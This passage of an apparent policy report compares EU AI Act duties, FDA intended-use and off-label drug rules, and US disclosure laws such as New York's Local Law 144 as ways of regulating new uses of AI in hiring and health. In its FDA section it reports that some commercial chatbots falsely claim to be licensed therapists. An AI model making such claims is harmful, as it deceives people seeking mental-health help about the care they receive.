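- show that the data used to train and test the system met the Act's quality criteria
- write technical documentation, and make sure the system keeps automatic logs
- arrange for a person to understand the rankings and overrule them where necessary
- check the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies, and add the CE mark
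- register itself and the system in the EU database

The agency would do the conformity assessment itself, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can require an outside assessor. As a deployer, it would also have to monitor the system and tell applicants that it was using AI.

The data requirement would probably be the hardest to meet, because the agency has never seen the chatbot's training data. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and many are allowed to simplify parts of their quality management, but they must still meet the requirements. The maximum fine for most breaches is the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, but for a small firm it is the lower of the two. An agency with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €60,000.

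The Act doesn't specify how regular a use must be before it modifies the system's purpose, so it is unclear whether one afternoon with 200 applications would make the agency a provider. If a single instruction is enough, many offices will become providers without noticing. If a regular process is required, an employer could avoid the duties by keeping its use of the chatbot informal. The Commission's draft guidelines leave the question to separate guidelines on Article 25. Those were still in preparation in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from the Brussels research centre CERRE.

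The position is simpler if the agency buys a product made for hiring. A software firm that sells an applicant-ranking tool under its own name is the provider from the start, and an employer that uses the tool as intended is only a deployer. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, adds the fine-tuner, which trains an existing model further, as a fourth role alongside the model provider, the firm that integrates the model into a product, and the deployer.

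In separate guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggests that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. The further training that changed Qwen 2's answers on Taiwan used roughly a thousandth of that threshold. A staffing firm that retrained a model on its past hiring decisions would probably also stay far below it. The firm would then avoid the duties for general-purpose models, but it would still be the provider of a high-risk system if it used the retrained model to rank applicants.

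### What the original maker must hand over

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and made the original provider's duties more specific. When another company becomes the provider under Article 25, the original provider must give it enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies. It must also disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide targeted access for testing and validation. Trade secrets remain protected. A provider that refuses now risks a fine, which could reach €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion.

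This duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the advertising agency ignored that restriction and ranked applicants, it would still become the provider and have all of a provider's duties, but it would have no right under this paragraph to the documents it needed to fulfil them. The chatbot's maker could also close the agency's account for breach of contract.

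A reasonable argument for this exception is that a company that never offered its product for hiring should not have to help others use it that way. For a customer that obeys the law, the exception works much like a ban, because the customer could hardly document a system it knows so little about. A customer that ignores the supplier's terms may well ignore the Act too, and then neither the supplier nor the regulator is likely to hear about the use.

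Article 25(4) might give the agency another way to get information. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies this covers and introduced fines for breaches. The paragraph has no exception for a supplier that forbids high-risk uses, although such a supplier would presumably answer that it never agreed to supply a hiring system. Its exemption for free, open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. On a literal reading, a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download could therefore have to make written agreements with companies it does not know.

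### When a ban in the terms of service is not enough

The Commission's draft guidelines would make it harder for suppliers to rely on such restrictions. If a supplier presents a system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help a supplier whose examples or advertising promoted them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed general-purpose systems are high-risk. It points out that many suppliers explicitly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

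If the Dublin agency's chatbot was already high-risk for this reason, the agency did not make it high-risk by using it to rank applicants. The supplier would be the provider, and the agency would have only a deployer's lighter duties. The supplier would have to give the agency documents under Article 25(2) only if it had described a limited purpose for the chatbot, such as writing advertisements, without clearly ruling out high-risk uses. Few suppliers of general chatbots are likely to describe their products that way.

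The supplier's description of its product can also determine which authority is in charge, even when the use is the same. The Commission's AI Office supervises the company that made the chatbot if that company also developed the model inside it and is the provider of the high-risk system. If the agency has become the provider, an Irish authority supervises the agency.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

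### The delay and the systems already on sale

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the European Union published the Omnibus, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow did not exist. According to European Parliament Research, Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. In December 2026 the Dublin agency could therefore rank applicants without having to meet any of the high-risk duties, though laws on discrimination and data protection already applied.

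The Act also mostly exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. A vendor that sells one copy of a hiring product in November 2027 may keep selling the same type and model to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

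This exemption resembles the one for ongoing uses under TSCA, and it gives vendors a similar reason to start before the deadline. It may not last as long, because Inhance could run the same process for forty years, while software firms change their products often. But replacing the model inside a hiring product with a newer version might not always count as a significant change of design. If it did not, the product could keep its exemption even if its rankings changed completely.

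### Registering systems that companies judge exempt

A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must still register its system in the EU database before putting it on the market. The Commission originally proposed abolishing this requirement, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains, but the final law kept it and shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt or list the countries where it is available. They must still describe its intended purpose and identify the Article 6(3) condition they rely on.

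A rejected applicant could therefore find out that a provider considers its product "preparatory", but not how the provider reached that conclusion. National authorities can request the full assessment, which the provider must write before selling the system, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But the database now gives them less information for deciding which assessments to request.

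The database is also a poor guide to who is using AI. Public authorities must register their own use of most high-risk systems, but private employers that use a product as intended don't have to. A vendor that sold one ranking tool to 5,000 companies would make one entry. The Dublin agency would also have to make an entry if it became a provider by using a chatbot to rank applicants, even for only one job.

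### Comparison with a significant new use rule

| | SNUR | Annex III of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it lists | Uses of a particular chemical | Uses of any AI system |
| Who can add a use | EPA, by regulation | The Commission, within the eight areas, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Who first decides whether a use is covered | The company | The provider, which may also judge its system exempt |
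| Steps before the use begins | Notice at least 90 days ahead, then a decision from EPA | Self-assessment and registration, with outside assessment for some biometric systems |
| Treatment of earlier uses | EPA leaves out ongoing uses | Most systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly |
| Who has duties | Manufacturers, importers and processors | Providers and deployers |

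A single list for all AI systems saves a lot of work. EPA has to write SNURs chemical by chemical, while Annex III will apply to a new model on the day someone first offers it for use in hiring. But the list may omit harmful uses. For instance, it covers credit scoring but has no specific entry for choosing tenants.

The Commission must review the list every year and can add a use if its risks are at least as great as those of the uses already listed. The criteria include how many people the system could affect, how much they depend on the result and how easily someone could reverse it. Like the factors in TSCA, these are largely about exposure. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to an addition and can extend that period by three months. The Commission cannot add a ninth area, so regulating a harmful use outside the existing eight as high-risk would require new legislation.

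Once the transition is over, the Act's duties won't depend on whether a use is new. If an employer begins ranking applicants in 2029 and the authorities discover it in 2039, the employer cannot defend itself, as Inhance did, by pointing to how long the practice has gone on.

But in most cases no official examines the system before it affects anyone. That spares employers the delays that companies face at EPA, but it also means a vendor with a poor understanding of bias could approve its own product, register it and start selling it the same day. The closest equivalent to a SNUN is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some organizations must complete before they first use certain high-risk systems. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They have to send the results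 to the national authority, but they don't have to wait for an answer. A private employer like the Dublin agency does not have to do the assessment.

Protection therefore depends on what authorities check afterwards. The EPA set conditions for GenX in advance but did not inspect the factory for eight years. European authorities will have far more companies to oversee and will usually start with only the provider's own account of its system.

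### Who is able to test the system

Engler argued in 2022 that the company using a model for a high-risk purpose should bear all the regulatory duties, provided it received the model itself and not just online access. With its own copy, the company could test the model as much as it liked, use other AI models to search for faults, or remove parts of it. Customers who use a model through the developer's servers pay for each piece of text they send, which discourages extensive testing. Engler wanted developers to hand over the model, along with documentation of its data and training, whenever they sold it for purposes such as hiring, medicine, education or finance. Regulators could then hold one company responsible for each use.

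The Act also places the main duties on whoever puts a system to a high-risk use, but it gives them documents and "targeted technical access" rather than the model itself. This is less useful for testing than having the model, but it makes theft less likely and lets the developer keep control of its product. Engler acknowledged that transferring models would not reduce malicious uses such as fake pornography and would probably make them slightly worse.

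Small deployers would gain little from Engler's proposal. The Dublin agency has no engineers who could examine a large model and probably no computer that could run it. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observes more generally that an organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Wang and colleagues explain that older tools were easier to test because developers held back some data with known answers and compared the tool's predictions with those answers. The agency has no such answers for its 200 applicants, because it will never learn how well the people it rejected would have done the job.

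It also has too few applicants to detect discrimination from its own records. Suppose the chatbot shortlists 20 per cent of one group and 16 per cent of another that is equally qualified. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,450 applicants from each group. If the groups were the same size, an agency with 200 applicants a year would need more than 14 years to collect that many. A vendor with 100 such customers could do so in about eight weeks if they shared their results. This is a strong reason to make vendors and model makers responsible for at least some of the testing.

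The agency could still run some useful tests without a copy of the model. It could submit each application twice, changing only the name, and see whether the ranking changed. The Omnibus allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the agency would first need to have that data.

The chatbot's maker cannot do all the testing either, because it doesn't know what its customers will ask for. If the office manager asked for people who would suit "a young team", the chatbot might rank older applicants lower even if the maker had found no age bias in testing.

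## Medical chatbots and off-label drugs: regulating what the seller claims

US medical law, like the AI Act, classifies a product mainly by the purpose its seller gives it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a drug or medical device for that purpose, but doctors and patients often find other uses. Research on prescribing gives some idea of how those uses turn out. General chatbots raise a similar problem, because many people ask them health questions even though their makers mostly don't sell them as medical products.

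### Intended use

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A flat wooden stick is a device if a company sells it for examining throats, but not if it is sold for making ice lollies. FDA judges intent mainly from the company's labels, advertisements and other statements. Its regulations also let it consider the product's design and any unadvertised use the company knows about. For an approved product, though, FDA may not infer a new intended use merely because the company knows that doctors use the product that way.

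FDA approves a drug for particular uses, called indications. A company that wants to advertise another use must first give FDA evidence for it, and a device maker needs a new clearance or approval for a major change in intended use. These rules resemble a significant new use rule (SNUR), except that they apply when a company begins to claim a new use rather than when it begins the use itself. A doctor who thinks an epilepsy drug may relieve nerve pain can prescribe it "off-label" without notifying anyone.

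Companies therefore have little reason to study a use that doctors have already adopted. An outside expert quoted in HealthDay's *'Off-Label' Prescription Drug Use Common* said that a new claim takes two expensive randomised controlled trials. The company can legally earn money from off-label prescriptions without those trials, as long as it doesn't promote the off-label use. In 2004 Warner-Lambert, which made the epilepsy drug gabapentin, pleaded guilty to charges over promoting it for off-label uses and agreed to pay $430 million.

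### How often doctors prescribe off-label, and with what results

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a 2001 national survey of which drugs US doctors used for which diagnoses to estimate how often 160 common drugs were used off-label. About 150 million of 725 million uses, or 21 per cent, were off-label. Strong scientific evidence supported only 27 per cent of those, which left about 109 million uses that year with little or no scientific support. 83 per cent of gabapentin use was off-label.

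Some of the poorly supported uses may have worked, because nobody had tested them properly. FDA approved gabapentin for one kind of nerve pain in 2002, so some of its off-label use in the survey soon became approved. About 41 million of the off-label uses already had strong support. If doctors had needed FDA's permission for each new use, patients would have waited for those treatments too.

*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) measured harm by following 46,021 adults at primary care clinics in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. According to HMP Global Learning Network, 11.8 per cent of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9 per cent of those lacked strong evidence. The off-label share was lower than in the US survey, but the Quebec study covered only new prescriptions in primary care, while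 the US survey covered office-based doctors generally and a selected list of drugs.

Patients had 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 months of taking a drug for an approved use, compared with 19.7 for off-label use. After adjusting for other differences, the team found a 44 per cent higher risk with off-label use. The increase was 54 per cent for off-label uses without strong evidence and 10 per cent for those with it. The 10 per cent increase could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with an increase of up to 38 per cent.

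In this study, the evidence for a use seems to have mattered more than whether a regulator had approved it. But the comparison may exaggerate the harm from off-label prescribing. A commentator in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* pointed out that patients who receive drugs off-label are probably already more vulnerable, which may be why the original trials excluded them. Statistical adjustment can't fully correct for that. The study also measured harms but not benefits, and a patient with no approved treatment might reasonably accept more risk.

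The Quebec team could compare these groups only because the doctors had to record the reason for each new prescription. Elsewhere doctors usually don't have to, which is one reason nobody had studied the question systematically before, according to The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown*. Eguale and colleagues recommended designing electronic health records to track the reason for a treatment and its outcome. With such records, a regulator could find harmful uses that no company had claimed.

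### General chatbots and health products

An off-label drug has passed the FDA's review for another use, but a general chatbot has usually had no medical review because its maker sells it as an assistant for all kinds of tasks. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots fall outside the FDA's remit.

A company can sell a health product without claiming that it treats anything. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and invited people to connect their medical records and fitness apps. It said that it did not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment, but a user can still paste in blood test results and ask what is wrong.

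In a study that experts discussed at an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, nearly a quarter of people who used large language models said they had used one for mental health. Those uses could range from a question about sleep to a suicidal crisis, so the figure is weak evidence of how much depended on the advice. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Such claims are hard to handle under a law based on the seller's statements. If the advertisements describe a companion but the chatbot generates "I am a licensed therapist", FDA could argue that the company has made a medical claim. The company could reply that it never wrote the sentence or wanted it to appear.

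Congress has also excluded some health software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Another covers certain software that helps health professionals make decisions, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA, in its updated guidance, considers whether such software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it. Patients are not health professionals, so a chatbot maker could not use this exclusion for diagnoses offered to them. The maker is protected mainly because it doesn't claim to offer diagnoses.

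Companies plan their products around these boundaries. Dexcom, which sells glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that gives users personal recommendations. It calls these wellness recommendations and said that it did not need to submit the feature to FDA. Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives people individual advice by phone, calls its service cognitive behavioural therapy. It joined an FDA pilot that lets companies collect data from real use without first getting authorisation.

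Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. By September 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. A company that tests its chatbot on medical questions and advertises the results may need FDA review, while a competitor that says nothing about medicine can give much the same answers without it. The law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid saying, and perhaps finding out, how well their chatbots answer medical questions.

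### FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

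The FDA suggests judging risk by what the software does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. A chatbot that explains what a cholesterol reading measures would be at the lowest level, and a mistake might do little harm. A chatbot that advises someone with chest pain to stay at home is directing an action, and a mistake could kill that person.

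This could help FDA decide how much evidence to demand for a device, but it does not settle which chatbots are devices, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, is content with the current legal definition. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asked FDA not to apply the word "device" to tools outside that definition. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would probably require Congress to change the definition, because the current one depends on the maker's intention.

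Where a product is a device, FDA would expect its manufacturer to evaluate the finished product and not the foundation model alone. But the manufacturer may be unable to see the model's training, testing, limitations and updates, among other things, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Under FDA's proposed remedy, a "master file", a model developer would voluntarily send FDA confidential information, which device makers could refer to in their own applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to a gel capsule maker giving FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

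The AI Act instead requires the original provider, in some cases, to give documents to the company building on its system. A master file protects trade secrets better, but the developer can refuse to provide one. Even with a file, the device maker can't fully inspect the main component of the product it must test, and the developer may update that component at any time. FDA asked for ideas on how to detect such updates through contracts or technical controls.

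FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Lenz notes that FDA has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. FDA has good reason to be cautious, because companies don't always finish the studies they promise. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a survey of drugs that FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further study.

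### Proposals to approve foundation models

Some researchers have proposed extending the FDA's methods to AI outside medicine. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, drew on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It compared foundation models to Class III medical devices, the group the FDA considers riskiest, and recommended that developers prove a model's safety to a regulator before selling it. In high-risk fields, the regulator would also have to approve each application built on the model. If hiring were one of those fields, a software firm that sells staffing agencies a tool for ranking job applicants would need approval for the tool, even if the underlying model had already been approved.

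The institute acknowledged that medical devices are not general-purpose, so the FDA mostly tests safety and effectiveness in narrow contexts. A similar review of a foundation model might miss unexpected abilities or harms that arise only when many companies rely on the same model. The cost of approval could also favour large developers.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more sceptical about approving models. This US research group argues that the FDA's approach works best for a finished application, where a regulator can check whether it does a particular job. For a foundation model, nobody can list in advance every harm to test for. The group would still require developers to document their models and training data, because people who evaluate applications need that information.

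AI Now also stresses effectiveness, which AI policy often neglects. A tool that ranks job applicants might treat every group equally and still do no better than random selection. It would pass a test for bias alone, but a regulator that required evidence of benefit would reject it. AI Now distinguishes the users of an AI system from the people it is used on, who often have less power. A patient can at least ask a doctor about an off-label prescription, but a job applicant doesn't choose the ranking tool and may not know about it.

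The US government has not adopted formal licensing. An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary review of the most advanced models, without authority to approve or block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The next month, an outgoing White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that officials had still created something close to an FDA for AI, because companies had withheld or delayed models under government pressure, and complained that nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release. If so, developers faced approval-style delays without knowing which tests they had to pass.

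### What counts as the product

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who has studied the FDA's history, doubts that its approval system would transfer easily to AI. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) describes the system as a combination of required experiments and a veto. The experiments give the regulator evidence for its decision, and the veto gives companies a reason to do the experiments properly. Both depend on knowing what the product is.

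Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so if 10,000 patients take it and 20 develop liver damage, the regulator can combine their experiences. But customers can cheaply retrain a foundation model, as happened with Qwen 2, or connect it to new tools, so reports of harm from one version may be of little use in assessing another.

A regulator would have to decide which changes to a model create a new product. If 1,000 firms each adapted a model ten times a year, counting every version would mean 10,000 reviews, while counting only the original would mean one. Carpenter warns that dangerous products could go undetected under either rule. Inspectors reviewing every version would have less time for each and might miss a serious fault, while a harmful adaptation might never be inspected if only the original counted.

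The possible harms are also harder to list. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have standard ways to measure this damage. AI regulators would have to consider harms that have never occurred. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator could review deployers instead of developers, though many deployers, like the Dublin agency, could not test a model thoroughly.

Neither work concludes that approval is impossible. Carpenter suggests developing tests for a standard set of models, adapting the tests to new variants and watching for new risks. A small number of large developers would also be easier to oversee. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies providing computing power might be able to detect large unreported training runs.

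FDA defines a medical AI product by what its seller claims it does, which avoids part of the problem of regulating general-purpose models. If a company sells software for summarising hospital discharge notes, FDA can require tests of those summaries, even though the underlying model can do many other things. Updates are still difficult to handle because results from last year's model may not apply to this year's. The approach also depends on companies saying what their products are for, which the maker of a general chatbot can largely avoid doing.

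### When users find the use themselves

A rule based on what sellers claim works well against a company that wants to sell a new use to many people, because the company has to advertise the use and officials can read the advertisements. By contrast, EPA has to inspect a factory to find out whether workers wear respirators. A rule based on claims could have applied to the Korean humidifier disinfectants, which companies sold for the use that proved deadly. It could also cover a vendor that advertises a chatbot for ranking job applicants.

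Regulating sellers' claims would not have revealed the PFAS in Inhance's containers, since nobody advertised the chemicals. It also would not apply when the Dublin office manager pastes 200 applications into a chatbot that its maker sells only for writing copy. The EU's draft presumption about broadly marketed systems would help where suppliers leave the purpose vague, but not where users ignore a clear and consistent restriction.

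US law accepts a similar gap for drugs partly because a doctor normally decides whether a patient should take them. Doctors are trained and can lose their licences or be sued if they prescribe carelessly, and insurers can refuse to pay. Even with these checks, almost three-quarters of the off-label use that Radley and colleagues found had little or no scientific support. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no doctor checking the answer, and an office manager who uses one to rank job applicants needs no licence.

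Records could reveal some of these uses, as they did in Quebec. Chatbot companies could check their logs to see how often people ask about medicines or symptoms. But if FDA treated a company's knowledge of a medical use as evidence that the company intended it, the company would have a reason not to check. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring companies to report common uses without treating the reports as claims. FDA could then ask for tests or warnings, but many people would already be relying on the answers.

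## Do deployers report their uses? New York's hiring law and the US federal inventory

An employer usually knows what it uses a chatbot for, while the chatbot company would have to search its logs to find out that customers were ranking job applicants. Two sets of American rules therefore require the deployer to disclose the use. New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that assess job applicants with automated tools, and federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The agencies have disclosed thousands of uses, but few New York employers seem to have disclosed any, and outsiders can't tell how many were required to.

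### What triggers Local Law 144

New York passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

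Suppose a staffing agency in New York uses a chatbot to rank applicants for a warehouse job. The law applies if the ranking counts for 40 per cent of the decision and experience and an interview count for 30 per cent each. It doesn't apply if the agency swaps the weights of the ranking and the interview, even if it hires the same people. Few recruiters work with exact percentages, so the agency can easily describe its process in the way that suits it. In the EU the tool could count as high-risk in both cases, because material influence on the decision may be enough.

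The agency makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to disclose it. The law also doesn't cover some earlier steps in recruitment. As the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains, an employer doesn't need an audit to use AI to search a bank of CVs or choose whom to invite to apply, because only people who have applied for a specific job count as candidates.

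An employer that considers itself covered must publish a summary of the audit on its website, with the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. It must also include "impact ratios", which are each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool shortlists 20 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

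At least 10 business days before using such a tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. It can give this notice in the job advertisement, by post or e-mail, or in a general statement on its careers page, which can cover every later vacancy.

This differs from a significant new use notice under TSCA, because the employer doesn't have to send anything to a regulator or wait for a decision. The city keeps no central register of audits. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although laws against discrimination still apply. The vendor that built the tool has no duties under Local Law 144.

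### Looking for notices on 391 websites

In autumn 2023, researchers recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for these disclosures as a job seeker would. Their paper, *Null Compliance* (2024), covers 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

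The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Even these figures may overstate how often employers in general post these documents, because the researchers had added to their pool the 14 employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study that summer. If all 14 stayed in the final pool of 511, about 11 would have ended up in the sample of 391.

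The researchers could count the employers that had complied with the law, but not those that had broken it. About 95 per cent had no audit on their websites, but an employer without one might not use an automated tool, or might give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it has hidden or kept private. Only some of these are breaches, and a visitor to the website can't tell which explanation applies. The researchers call this "null compliance".

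Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One firm reported that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law changed this firm's practice without producing a notice, which is another reason not to measure the law's effect by the number of notices.

Employers have a strong reason not to publish a bad result. A published ratio of 0.6 would give applicants' lawyers some of their evidence for a discrimination suit, which can cost far more than the fine for not publishing. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, though the law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts separately.

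The published audits are consistent with that incentive. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

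### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received very few, partly because of the telephone system. When auditors rang 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, adds that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

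Rejected applicants rarely know a tool was involved, and better telephone routing would not have solved this larger problem. The department asks people who complain for the tool's name and type, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer has posted no notice.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of those who did them, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. All 32 companies were included because outside researchers had already found their audits online. The comparison therefore shows that the department checked published audits poorly, but it doesn't cover employers that had published none.

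The commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office could have helped, but the auditors found that the department had not consulted it when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

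The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding unreported violations. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread. The second reason is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence. *Null Compliance* had said the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that it had this power.

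Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes could lead the department to start searching for violations, but it would still have to find out how each employer weighs a tool's output before it could show that the law applied.

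Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that, three years after an earlier audit, New York City still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its own agencies use.

### Colorado's law on high-risk AI

Colorado planned to require more of private deployers than New York does, but its law never took effect. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments on deployers of systems that made consequential decisions or were a "substantial factor" in them. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it began in February 2026. In 2025 they could agree only to postpone it to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January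 2027. It applies where automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments but keeps duties to disclose information and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Enforcement may be delayed because the AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's law in court. The legal news site LawFuel reports that a stay on enforcement covers the new version until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

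### What federal agencies must list

The federal inventory began with an executive order in December 2020, and Congress later made it a legal requirement. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets the rules. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to list "use cases", meaning the situations in which they use AI, whether they built the system or bought it. The list includes uses still being developed or tested, so a use can appear before it affects anyone. But agencies report only once a year and don't need OMB's approval to begin a new use. A use that starts just after one deadline could run for almost a year before it appears in the inventory.

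To reduce paperwork, OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including scheduling meetings, sorting e-mail, generating code and writing first drafts. A federal office that drafts letters with a chatbot only has to confirm that this happens somewhere in the agency. If the same office uses the chatbot to rank job applicants, that use needs its own entry, with details including the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, the vendor and the date the use began.

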